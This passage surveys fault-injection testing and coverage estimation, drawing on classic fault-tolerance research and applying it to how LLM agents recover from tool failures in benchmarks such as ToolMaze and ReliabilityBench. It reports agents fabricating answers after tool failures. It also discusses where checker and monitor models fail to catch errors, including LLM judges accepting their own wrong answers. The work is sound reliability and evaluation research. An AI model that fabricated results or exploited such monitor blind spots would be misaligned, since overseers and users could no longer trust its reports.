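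A second fault may also arrive before the system has recovered from the first. If this always makes recovery fail, the effective coverage is roughly C × (1 − r × d), where r is the rate of further faults and d is the average recovery time. For example, an agent with 90% coverage that needs 10 seconds to recover has an effective coverage of about 81% if another tool failure arrives every 100 seconds on average. If one arrives every few hours, the difference is negligible.

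Arlat and colleagues concluded that the final level of coverage usually matters more than the speed of recovery, because recovery is normally very short compared with the time between faults. But *Estimation of time-dependent coverage* reports that delay can have "an extremely important effect". Both findings can hold because the effect of delay depends on how long recovery takes relative to the time between faults. Delay may therefore matter for agents, since their tools may fail every few seconds during an outage.

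Testers can include overlapping faults in an estimate by treating them as separate classes. In *An Approach to Experimentally Obtain Service Dependability Characteristics of the Jgroup/ARM system*, Helvik, Meling and Montresor tested software that restarts failed copies of a service on other machines. They crashed up to three of eight machines at random times in each run. Afterwards they sorted the runs by whether they had a single crash or two or three overlapping crashes, and used the results for each class to estimate the service's availability. Because the runs are sorted afterwards, the tester doesn't need to predict how long each recovery will take.

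Multiplying coverage by a fault rate also assumes that coverage is the same in real use as in the test. Popov and Strigini discuss a favourable case, in which engineers expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in operation. If only the intensity changes, the proportions of the different faults stay the same and the estimate should still apply, as long as the faults don't start to overlap. But if the mix of faults or tasks changes, coverage could in principle take any value from 0 to 1. An airline could therefore raise its tools' failure rate from 1% to 20% in testing to save time, but it would have to keep the mix of faults and tasks realistic and account for the extra runs in which several calls fail.

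### The Delta-4 network

Arlat and colleagues applied the whole method to Delta-4, a fault-tolerant computer network developed in a European research project. Their test network had four nodes, each with a host computer and a controller that connected the host to the other nodes. A faulty controller was supposed to detect its fault and disconnect its own node. A communication protocol was supposed to keep the remaining nodes working together and agreeing on which messages had arrived and in what order.

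The researchers injected faults into the controller of one node while the nodes exchanged messages. They forced the signals on up to three pins at a time to 0 or 1, choosing the pins from 86 chips. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks of continuous testing. Sensors on the injection equipment showed whether each fault had become an error, and in one typical set of experiments 93% of the faults did.

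An early version of the network tolerated 85.02% of these errors, and a revised protocol raised this to 90.32%. The best version combined a later protocol with a duplicated controller that could check itself more thoroughly. It tolerated all but 18 of 4,019 errors, a coverage of 99.55%, with 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%. Arlat and colleagues attribute most of the final improvement to the new controller, because the later protocol made no significant difference with the old controller.

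To turn coverage into reliability, they compared the average time before the network's first failure with that of a single node. Call the failure rate of one node λ. Four nodes together fail at a rate of 4λ, and the researchers assumed that 10% of these failures start in a controller. If every controller fault that the network doesn't tolerate brings it down, the network fails at a rate of about:

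4λ × 0.10 × 0.0045 = 0.0018λ

On average, then, the network would run about 560 times as long as a single node before its first failure. Arlat and colleagues give this pessimistic gain as 500, using a full formula that also allows for repairs.

The optimistic figure for the gain is 2,000. It assumes that the network can carry on with two nodes, so it counts only the five or so of the 18 bad cases in which all three healthy nodes disconnected. In the other 13 or so, the fault caused one healthy node to disconnect along with the faulty one. Uncertainty in the coverage estimate widens the pessimistic figure to 400–800 and the optimistic one to 800–4,000. The optimistic range is wide, as expected for an estimate that depends on about five runs.

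These ranges leave out a larger uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the other 90% of node failures start in the host computers and that the network handles all of them, because the hosts vote on their results. The experiments injected no faults into the hosts. If the network failed to handle one host fault in 100, the gain would fall from about 560 to about 26 under the same formula. An airline would be doing something similar if it tested its booking tool thousands of times but assumed perfect recovery from payment failures without testing it.

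The 99.55% is also specific to the mix of faults the researchers injected. They used mainly intermittent faults because they considered these the most likely, but they give no field data on how often each kind occurs. They leave weighting the results by real fault rates to future work. Weighting can't account for real faults outside the tested classes, which is a problem of assumption coverage.

A companion study, *Fault Injection for Formal Testing of Fault Tolerance* (Avresky, Arlat and colleagues, 1996), used fault injection to find defects in another Delta-4 protocol, which coordinates several copies of the same program. Other engineers had already verified the protocol's specification mathematically. Avresky and colleagues turned its table of states into a tree of every path the protocol should be able to follow. They then chose faults and messages that would steer the implementation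 down particular paths, and compared the outcomes with the tree.

This revealed two defects. One was in the code that checked the signatures the copies exchanged. The designer had seen the program misbehave intermittently but had struggled to find the cause. The other was a wrong variable in the table of states, which the programmers had already corrected in the code. The first defect is the stronger argument for testing recovery code that engineers have formally verified, because verifying a specification doesn't rule out mistakes in the program that implements it. The study doesn't estimate how often the protocol fails, because the researchers chose the faults to find defects.

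### Why higher coverage can mean more failures

Coverage is also a poor way to compare two programs, even when testers measure it correctly. Schirmeier and colleagues illustrate this with a program of eight instructions that prints "Hi". It uses 16 bits of memory and takes eight processor cycles, so there are 128 possible bit flips. The output is spoiled by 48 of them, which gives coverage of 62.5%. The researchers then add four instructions at the start that do nothing. The program now takes twelve cycles and has 192 possible bit flips, but the same 48 spoil the output. Coverage rises to 75%, although the program is no safer.

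Leaving out dormant faults doesn't solve the problem. Schirmeier and colleagues replace the idle instructions with ones that read the memory and discard the result. The program now reads the flipped bits, so the added faults count as activated, and coverage is 75% again.

The same thing happened with a real protection method, which adds checksums and keeps a second copy of important data. It raised the coverage of SYNC2 from 87.07% to 98.76%. But the protected program took about 32 times as long to run and used nearly twice as much memory, so a bit flip was much more likely to hit it. The number of possible bit flips that caused a failure rose from about 86 million to 502 million, making failure almost six times as likely. In another test program, the same method added hardly any running time and cut the number of these bit flips by a factor of about 1,600. Coverage rose for both programs,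 even though the method made the first more likely to fail and the second less likely.

Schirmeier and colleagues recommend comparing the total number of faults that would cause a failure. Testers who have only a sample can estimate this total by multiplying the share of experiments that failed by the number of possible faults. When faults are rare and equally likely at every point, this total is proportional to the probability that a run fails.

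For agents, the number of tool calls plays a similar role to running time and memory, because each call is another chance for a tool to fail. Suppose that 1% of calls fail and that two agents each perform 10,000 tasks. The first makes 10 calls per task, so it encounters 1,000 failures. If it recovers from 90% of them, 100 remain. The second makes 30 calls per task and encounters 3,000 failures. If it recovers from 95%, 150 remain, which is more than the first agent leaves despite the better recovery rate. To match the first agent, the second would have to recover from about 96.7% of its failures.

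Like the program with idle instructions, an agent can raise its coverage without becoming more reliable. If the agent that makes 10 calls adds 10 unnecessary lookups and always recovers when one of them fails, its coverage rises from 90% to 95%, but it still leaves 0.010 unrecovered failures per task.

Comparing agents by unrecovered failures per task avoids this mistake, provided that both perform the same tasks. A buyer would still need to know how often each agent succeeds without faults, because the extra calls may be worthwhile if they raise that success rate. The calculation also treats all calls as equally likely to fail, whereas a payment service may fail more often than a fare lookup. With enough data, the airline could replace the single 1% rate with a separate failure rate and coverage for each tool.

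Agents are also more likely than the programs Schirmeier and colleagues tested to meet several faults in one run. Two bit flips in one short run are so unlikely that a tester can ignore them. But if 1% of tool calls fail independently, an agent that makes 30 calls per task will meet at least one failure in about 26% of its tasks and two or more in about 3.6%. About one in seven tasks with a failure would therefore have more than one, and single-fault tests don't cover those tasks.

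## What happens to the estimate when its assumptions are wrong?

A coverage estimate applies only to the faults that testers injected and the tasks they ran. Suppose the airline's agent recovers from 98% of injected tool failures, and that this figure is exact. In real use, some tool failures will be kinds nobody injected, and the 98% doesn't apply to them.

### Failures outside the fault model

David Powell, who worked on Delta-4, proposed a way to account for this in 1992. As Powell (2004) restates it in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, the probability that a system behaves correctly is:

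Pr(correct) = Pr(correct | X) × Pr(X) + ε

X is the fault model, the set of faults the engineers assume. Fault injection can estimate Pr(correct | X), the probability of correct behaviour when the real faults fit that model. Pr(X) is the assumption coverage, the probability that the real faults fit the model. The last term, ε, is the probability that they don't fit and the system behaves correctly anyway.

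Suppose the airline's fault model includes 85% of the tool failures that its agent encounters in use. Recovery from modelled failures then contributes 0.98 × 0.85 = 83.3% to the overall recovery rate. The agent might recover from none or all of the remaining 15%, so the overall rate lies between 83.3% and 98.3%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 98% estimate more precise but would not narrow this 15-point gap. Even if the agent recovered from every modelled failure, its guaranteed minimum recovery rate would be only 85%.

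The true figure depends on behaviour that nobody tested. Suppose the testers injected only error messages and timeouts that occur before the tool acts, and the missing 15% is made up of lost replies (10%) and false confirmations (5%). If the agent recovers from 75% of the lost replies and 55% of the false confirmations, ε is about 0.10 and overall recovery is about 94%. But the testers could learn those recovery rates only by injecting the missing failures, which would add them to the fault model.

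Engineers who have to justify a figure therefore tend to count ε as zero. They can still try to raise it. In a set of lecture slides, Kopetz (2004) recommends a "never-give-up" strategy that takes over when reality violates the fault model. For the airline, the harness might pass any booking in an unrecognised state to a human. (Kopetz defines assumption coverage the other way round, as the probability that the assumptions fail, so the 85% here would be 15% in those slides.)

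A fault model usually combines several assumptions, all of which must hold. Powell's example is a network in which computers fail only by crashing, no more than a given number of them fail, and every message arrives within a known time. A tester of the airline agent might assume that tools fail only in the listed ways, that at most one failure occurs in each task, and that no request is still in transit after a minute. If each assumption holds independently in 95% of the affected tasks, all three hold in only about 86%.

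### Why a broader fault model can make a system less reliable

An obvious response is to assume less about how things fail. Powell compares two assumptions about faulty computers in a network. The narrow one is that a faulty computer crashes, meaning it stops and sends nothing more. The broad one is that it may do anything, including sending different wrong values to different neighbours. The broad assumption can't be false, because it allows every behaviour, including crashing.

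Tolerating arbitrary faults is much harder than tolerating crashes. If computers fail only by crashing, a system needs k + 1 of them to survive k faults, because any computer that still answers is right. The system needs at least 3k + 1 if faulty computers can do anything, because the healthy ones have to reach agreement despite conflicting messages.

Powell works this out for a ten-hour mission with computers that each fail once in five years on average, assuming that any failure other than a crash brings down the two-computer system. The results are roughly as follows.

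| Design | Share of failures that are crashes | Chance of system failure, per million missions |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | Any | 228 |
| Two computers, assuming crashes only | 99% | 4.6 |
| Two computers, assuming crashes only | 99.99% | 0.10 |
| Four computers, assuming nothing | Any | 0.31 |

The four-computer design is more reliable than the two-computer crash-only design if 99% of failures are crashes, and less reliable if 99.99% are. The two are equally reliable at about 99.94%. Above that point, the four-computer design is less reliable because it fails when any two of its computers fail, and four computers form six pairs while two form only one. Adding a spare computer to the crash-only design can also make it less reliable. If 99% of failures are crashes, the design fails about 6.9 times per million missions with three computers, which is more often than with two, because the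 third computer might also fail in some way other than crashing.

Engineers can also keep the narrow assumption and make it true more often. Powell describes GUARDS, a design for embedded computers in spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion. Its four-computer version allows for arbitrary failures. Its two-computer version assumes that computers fail only by crashing, and relies on each computer to check itself.

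The same trade-off exists for agents. An agent built on the assumption that any tool reply may be false would check every result against another source. It would catch more false confirmations, but each check is another call that can fail, and the agent would sometimes reject good results. Kaynar and colleagues had trouble with wrongly rejected results when they used a "Monitor", a second language model that reviews the agent's work. An early version judged only whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

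### Why a checker has no coverage of its own

Powell's formula leaves open what determines Pr(correct | X). It is tempting to treat this as a property of the recovery mechanism, which engineers can measure once and reuse. Popov and Strigini show why that is a mistake, using a system with a primary component that does the work and a checker that looks for errors in it. Their model has four steps:

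1. The environment supplies a demand x, meaning an input together with any stored data that affects the result. Q(x) is the probability of that demand.
2. The primary component produces an output y. What it produces depends on its faults, which nobody knows completely, so L(x, y) is the probability of output y for demand x across all the faulty versions that might exist.
3. The checker receives x and y, and either accepts the output or raises an alarm.
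4. The system fails if the output is wrong and the checker accepts it.

For any particular x and y, a given checker either misses the error or doesn't. Let m(x, y) be 1 if the output is wrong and the checker accepts it, and 0 otherwise. Then:

P(undetected failure) = Σₓ Q(x) Σᵧ L(x, y) m(x, y)

coverage = 1 − P(undetected failure) / P(primary fails)

Only m describes the checker. Q comes from the environment and L from the primary's faults, so the same checker has different coverage with a different primary. Popov and Strigini call the idea of measuring a checker in isolation "suspect or meaningless".

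Their example is a program that calculates the sine of x for values of x between 0 and 2. The checker raises an alarm if the answer is greater than 1 or exceeds x by more than a small margin, since a correct sine does neither. Suppose a bug makes one version of the program return 1.2. The checker catches this every time, so its coverage for that version is 100%. Its coverage is 0% for another version with a bug that makes it return half the correct value, because that answer never triggers the alarm.

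So correcting the primary doesn't always make the system safer. If programmers fix a bug that the checker always caught and accidentally introduce a rarer one that it always misses, the system fails more often even though the primary fails less often. Popov and Strigini can guarantee an improvement only when a change corrects the primary's response to some demands without breaking its response to any others.

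The final version of the Monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested has a gap like the one in the sine checker. It mostly starts work after an error message appears, and it checks whether the figures in the final answer occur in the tools' outputs. Across all faults, it cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, the Monitor cut fabricated answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. An airline that moved the same Monitor to tools with more silent failures would get less benefit from it.

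In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured the effect in simulated driving. A neural network drove a car through a virtual city, and a separate safety monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version with the same monitor on the same 2,400 scenarios. The table compares two of these versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

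| | Earlier network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later network drove better, but the car as a whole crashed more often because the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. It crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. Both networks drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that such reversals are common in real vehicles, but their experiment means that engineers can't assume they are impossible.

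### Cosmic rays and design faults

Popov and Strigini do accept the fault-injection estimate from the radiation test described earlier, because the physics of cosmic rays gives engineers a good reason to expect the same proportions of faults in operation as in the laboratory.

Design faults are not governed by such physics. Each program has its own bugs, and a set of typical bugs may not resemble them. This is a problem for "dependability benchmarking", in which testers inject the same kinds of bugs into competing products and rank the products by how well they tolerate those bugs. Each test runs a product with all its real bugs plus an injected one. How the product handles the injected bug may have nothing to do with how it handles the real ones. The benchmark's error may also differ in size between products, so the best product could rank last.

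Popov and Strigini therefore object to the common habits of treating injected faults as a representative sample because they seem reasonably common, and of trusting the ranking while admitting that the absolute figures are unreliable. They accept fault injection as a way to find defects in recovery, and as a minimum standard that a buyer might use to reject any product that can't survive a basic set of faults. They want numerical forecasts to be supported by an argument specific to the system, and they call for researchers to compare such forecasts with what later happens in operation.

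Some tool failures resemble cosmic rays, and others are design faults. Timeouts caused by an overloaded network are somewhat like cosmic rays because their source is outside the agent and the airline can count them in its logs. The comparison is imperfect because overload may coincide with difficult bookings. A bug in the booking service that causes false confirmations is a design fault. It may affect every booking of one type and no others, and the false confirmations may stop overnight when someone fixes it. An injected rate of false confirmations is therefore a much weaker basis for a forecast than an injected rate of timeouts.

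### The effect of the workload

The estimate depends as much on the demands placed on the system as on the faults injected. In Folkesson and Karlsson's sorting experiment, the share of bit flips that led to an undetected wrong result varied by more than five percentage points when only the starting order of the data changed.

The researchers traced much of the variation to what was in the processor's cache, a small store for data in current use. A flipped bit in one of the numbers being sorted led to an undetected wrong result 43% of the time, compared with about 3% for other data. The processor's checks were designed to detect illegal memory accesses and instructions running in the wrong order, and a wrong number causes neither. The numbers made up 20% to 26% of the cache data at risk, depending on their starting order.

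Folkesson and Karlsson therefore tried measuring the two rates for one starting order and reweighting them to predict the results for the other 24. The predictions identified the orders with the highest rates but understated the differences between orders, ranging from 11.4% to 13.9% while the measured rates ranged from 9.6% to 16.9%. Reweighting works only if coverage within each class is the same for every input, which was only roughly true here.

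A second sorting program, given the same starting orders, varied much less. So a tester can't assume that a workload effect measured on one program applies to another that does the same job. For the airline, a recovery rate measured on single-passenger bookings may predict the rate on family bookings well for one agent and poorly for another.

### Do agents behave in the same way?

In an agent, the same language model often acts as both primary and checker. It chooses the tool calls and must also notice when something has gone wrong. Changing the model therefore changes both the errors and the chance of catching them.

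Suppose an old version of the airline agent meets 100 tool failures a day. It causes 60 of them by sending badly formed requests, and recovers from 58 of these because the error message explains the problem. The other 40 are faults in the tools, and it recovers from 32. Its coverage is 90%. A new version sends only 10 bad requests a day and corrects all of them, but still recovers from 32 of the 40 tool faults. Its coverage falls to 84%, although unrecovered failures drop from 10 to 8 a day. An airline that assumed 90% coverage for the new version would expect only 5 unrecovered failures a day.

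That example is an argument, but researchers have measured some of the effects it describes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked six small models to judge answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because in 79% of cases it repeated the same error or one compatible with it.

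How easily a judge catches an error depends on which model made it, even when the judge is a different model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model but only 17% of those written by a much stronger one. The stronger model's mistakes were usually consistent with the rest of its solution, whereas weak models often contradicted themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for three more capable models, which all spotted errors more easily when the weakest of the three had made them.

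Whether a model wrote an answer itself may matter less than how plausible the answer is. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model shown wrong answers it had not written changed 99% of those unrelated to the question, 93% of those that were clearly wrong, and 75% of the plausible ones. This would also explain why models miss their own errors, since a model presumably gives an answer because it finds that answer plausible. Under either explanation, an airline's model may make fewer mistakes as it improves, but those mistakes may be harder to catch.

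These experiments involved questions and answers, without tools. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) is a closer match. It examines agents whose models produced corrupted output because of injected hardware faults. The agents then had to notice and correct their own badly formed tool calls. The model with the highest share of badly formed calls (61.4%) still completed the task in 25.9% of the affected runs, while the model with the lowest share (2.3%) completed it in only 3.3%. This fits Popov and Strigini's warning, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

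Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, measured recovery from tool failures directly. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Hu tested versions of two small models on order-management tasks in which one tool call failed and an identical retry would succeed. On the same ten tasks, the 8-bit Qwen model's recovery rate was 50 percentage points lower than the 4-bit version's under one prompt and 35 points higher under another.

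The most extreme result came from a 3-bit version of Llama. On the same nine tasks, its recovery rate under five prompts was 0%, 67%, 78%, 94% and 100%. With the prompt that produced 0%, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions each recovered about 89% of the time on the tasks they could complete without faults. A certificate for either of those versions would have been useless for predicting how the 3-bit version recovers.

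Two details make this less alarming. In 31 of the 32 runs with that prompt, the 3-bit model gave up and reported a failure, which is a safe stop even though Hu counts it as unsuccessful. The prompts also differed in substance, since only one explicitly required the model to try repeatedly before declaring a tool permanently unavailable. The experiment therefore shows the effect of different instructions, not that small changes of wording matter this much.

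Hu also found that changing the model can unintentionally change the workload. Like many testers, Hu injected faults only into tasks that the agent could complete without faults. Under one prompt, the 8-bit Llama completed 19 such tasks and the 4-bit version completed 10. When each version was scored on its own tasks, the 4-bit version's recovery rate was 17.5 points higher. On the nine tasks that both could complete, their recovery rates were the same. The 8-bit version had looked worse because it was tested on more tasks.

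Not every prompt change has a large effect. Kraishan added a line asking agents to check each result, but the agents noticed no more faults than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs overall but did not help when a tool returned partial data. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) found that recovery advice changed success by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 percentage points in three comparisons, although missing results leave the last two inconclusive. Revised advice later helped GPT-4o mini, while two stronger models already completed every recoverable case. A strong model may therefore depend less on its prompt, at least for faults it can already handle.

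The harness can matter more than the prompt. When a file's permissions blocked access, DeepSeek-V4 reached a correct answer in 9.7% of runs. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions themselves, its success rate rose to 81.9%. The same change raised the smallest Llama model's success rate only from 0% to 4.2%, so a tester could not have predicted the new harness's effect on one model from its effect on the other.

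There is less evidence that an agent's coverage varies with the task. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that a model caught. But an agent needs to be able to estimate the right fare to notice a wrong one, and it may be able to do this for a direct flight between two large cities but not for a four-stop ticket with an infant. The airline could test this by injecting the same percentage error into the fares for both kinds of booking.

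## Which tool failures do agent tests inject, and what have they found?

Tests of AI agents inject faults at four main points: the connection to the company that runs the language model, the messages between cooperating agents, the layer between an agent and its tools, and the tools themselves. The injection point limits which real failures a test can imitate.

### Four places to inject a fault

Most agents reach their language model over the internet. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* presents a software package that tampers with this connection. It can replace the model's reply with a server error, delay it until the request times out, empty it, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters or return it in the wrong format. Each fault can affect the model's text or its tool calls, and can occur once, on the first three calls, on 30% of calls or on every call.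 The package offers 65 faults in total, 48 from combining these options and 17 that are more elaborate.

Faults injected at this point imitate an outage at the model's provider or a reply that hits a length limit. They imitate tool failures poorly because they change what the model sends to the tool rather than what the tool returns. For example, if the package alters the date in a tool call, the booking service works correctly but moves the traveller to the wrong day.

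The published results mostly concern groups of agents that write code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, faults cut the share of programming tasks solved by 49 percentage points for MapCoder, which works in a fixed sequence of steps, and by 18 to 24 points for three other systems. The only single agent with tools lost less than one point, on a different set of tasks. MapCoder lost the most with all four models tested, but the order of the other three coding systems varied. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. AgentChaos's own figures therefore contradict its claim that the systems rank the same with every model, which is its basis for attributing robustness to a system's architecture rather than its model.

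Other tests target the messages between agents. If the airline used one agent to look up a booking and another to change it, a tester could alter the booking reference passed between them. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects 15 kinds of fault into such systems by changing the agents' instructions, rewriting their outputs or misdirecting their messages. These faults imitate misunderstandings and malformed tool calls, but not a failure inside the booking service.

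In one experiment relevant to tool failures, they told an answer-checking agent to trust the answers unconditionally, then put errors into them. The system still completed 71% of the tasks it could do without faults when it used DeepSeek-V3, but only 6% with GPT-5, the stronger model, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully. An airline that tells its agent to treat the booking service as always right may have the same problem.

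Iannillo's ChaosLLM works at the third point, between the agent and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, which works at the same point for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. A tester can use this kind of layer with real tools and change anything the agent reads from them. But the layer changes only the replies, and the tool's records stay correct. If it returns a wrong fare once, the agent can find the right one by looking again. A real database error would produce the same wrong fare every time, so to imitate one, the tester has to corrupt every related reply consistently.

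A layer can also control whether the tool acts. It could imitate case (b), in which the airline changes the booking but the reply never arrives, by passing the request on and discarding the reply. But when MCP-Injector simulates an error or a lost reply, it never passes the request on, so the tool does nothing, as in case (a).

At the fourth point, the tester simulates the tool, and so writes both the tool and the fault. A simulated booking service can charge the fee and then lose the reply, or return the same wrong fare for every lookup, and the tester always knows the right answer. Faults are also easy to replay in simulation, and *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) replays them. However, a simulated tool fails only in ways its author thought of.

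Four of the main tests use simulated tools. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varies how often the tools fail. ToolMaze, from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), varies the kind of failure and the number of ways around it. ToolBench-X, from *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), keeps every task solvable. AgentOrchBench, from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), uses tools that return plausible but wrong numbers.

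A simulation can run the tool and then report a timeout, as in case (b), but ReliabilityBench and ToolMaze don't test this. When either test injects a timeout, it returns the timeout instead of running the tool, so retrying is always safe. An agent that retried every payment after a timeout would do well in both tests, but in real use it would charge some travellers twice.

Testers can inject faults at more than one point. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) mentions a system by Seyedghorban and colleagues that injects them around the model, the agents and the tools.

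| Test | Faults | Persistence | Injection point | Is there always a way to recover? | Source of the fault mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentChaos | Errors, timeouts, and empty, shortened, garbled or misformatted replies | Once, first three calls, 30% of calls, or every call | Connection to the model's provider | No | Its makers' choice |
| MAS-FIRE | 15 faults in plans, memory, reasoning, actions, instructions and messages | Depends on the fault | Agents' instructions, outputs and messages | No | Research literature, without frequencies |
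| MCP-Injector | Errors, delays, lost replies, wrong or invalid data | 91% permanent, 8% intermittent, 1% single calls | Between agent and tool | No | Problem reports on GitHub |
| ReliabilityBench | Timeouts, rate limits, and partial, outdated or reformatted data | Drawn afresh for each call | Simulated tool | Only for some faults | Preset weights, with no source given |
| ToolMaze | Error messages, or data that makes no sense | First call or every call | Simulated tool | Yes, or else a safe stop counts as success | Equal numbers of four kinds |
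| ToolBench-X | Five "hazards", from timeouts to conflicting sources | Depends on the task | Simulated tool | Yes | Its makers' categories, matched to suitable tasks |
| AgentOrchBench | Wrong counts that look normal | Every call | Simulated tool | No | Kinds of bug found in web services, in equal numbers |

### Fault intensity in ReliabilityBench

ReliabilityBench has tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta controls the faults with a single setting, the fault intensity λ. About 7.5% of tool calls fail at λ = 0.1, 17.5% at λ = 0.2 and 27.5% at λ = 0.3.

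Raising λ also changes the mix of faults. At 0.1, every fault is a timeout, a slow reply or an empty result. At 0.3, a fifth are changes in data format and another fifth are failures that spread from one tool to others. If an agent does worse at 0.3 than at 0.1, the cause could be more faults or harder ones.

Gupta ran experiments only at 0 and 0.2, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models. At 0.2, an agent using ReAct, a simple design that alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). An agent using Reflexion, which adds a step for reviewing mistakes, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). These rates count only explicit errors, and with so few faults the gap could easily be due to chance.

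The evidence comparing types of fault is even weaker. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs in which the only faults were timeouts, and 75 of 80 in which the only faults were rate limits, meaning refusals because the agent has sent too many requests. Gupta concludes from this four-run difference that rate limits do the most damage.

### Explicit and silent failures in ToolMaze

ToolMaze allows a better comparison, because Zhu and colleagues run the same 400 tasks with each kind of failure. A task is a series of calls to simulated tools, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and emailing the result. The researchers describe it as a graph in which arrows show which calls need the results of others. There are four levels:

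- C1 has a single path with no alternatives.
- C2 includes a tool that the agent can replace with another tool or a short series of tools.
- C3 includes a series of tools that the agent can replace with a different series.
- C4 combines several of these choices in one task.

Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds of failure. The failure is either explicit, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", or silent, which Zhu and colleagues call implicit. It is also either transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent. The agent should retry after a transient failure and find another path after a permanent one. C1 tasks have no other path, so after a permanent failure the agent succeeds by stopping and saying why.

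The recovery rate is the share of runs in which the agent retried, found another path or stopped correctly, counting only runs in which it encountered the fault. The average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were as follows.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Making a failure silent lowers the recovery rate by 54 percentage points if the failure is transient and by 21 if it is permanent, or 37 on average. Zhu and colleagues point out that the drop is smaller for permanent failures because agents recover from few of them, even explicit ones.

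All of these rates come from runs in which the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail and told it to check whether results made sense. Agents did much worse without the warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of tasks with a transient silent failure when warned and 7% when not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 76% of tasks with a transient explicit failure when warned, about the same as with no failure, but 49% without the warning.

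The silent failures in ToolMaze should also be fairly easy to notice. They include data that is physically impossible, contradicts itself, lacks required fields or is unrelated to the request. A false "change confirmed" message has none of these flaws, so ToolMaze's results probably overstate how often an agent would catch one.

### Are silent failures always worse?

Other tests had results similar to ToolMaze's. According to AgentChaos, shortened replies do more harm than server errors, because agents notice the errors and try again. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents passed about twice as many tests when tools failed to run as when tools returned poor data.

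ToolBench-X seems to contradict this. Tian and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks, each with one of five hazards. Averaging their results gives the success rates below, listed with an airline example of each hazard.

| Hazard | Airline example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right fare arrives in an unfamiliar format | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool's instructions are out of date | 42% |
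| Execution failure | The booking service times out | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Two tools disagree about the fare | 32% |
| Invocation error | The request loses its date on the way to the tool | 26% |

Agents did far worse with execution failures, which are explicit, than with output drift, which produces no error message. But with output drift, the tool's reply still contains the right answer, and the agent only has to extract it. The two types of failure also occur in different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

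The evidence therefore supports only the claim that agents recover less often from silent failures (wrong data) than from explicit ones (error messages) when the task and the duration of the failure are the same. Whether a failure is permanent matters nearly as much as whether it is silent. In ToolMaze, making a transient explicit failure permanent lowered recovery by 43 points, while making it silent lowered recovery by 54. A test report that gives only one recovery rate for explicit failures and one for silent failures would not show the effect of permanence.

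Every task in ToolBench-X has a way to recover, so the benchmark can also show why agents fail. Tian and colleagues automatically ran each task's recovery path to check that it led to the right answer, and fixed or removed tasks that didn't pass. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, still solved only 51% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45%.

On a sample of 200 tasks, the researchers let five models try again after each failure. Ten extra rounds of work raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short description of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. The agents could usually fix the problem once they knew what it was, so their main weakness was diagnosis. An airline couldn't rely on such hints, because someone would first have to notice that the agent had failed and work out why.

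### Silent failures on newer models

Dip and colleagues tested the most recent models in these experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. They asked the models to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the catalogue service might ignore one condition and return a count that was too high. It gave the same wrong count every time, with a normal success code and nothing in the reply to reveal the problem.

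| Model | Correct without a fault | Wrong count with a silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.1% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% | 59.0% |

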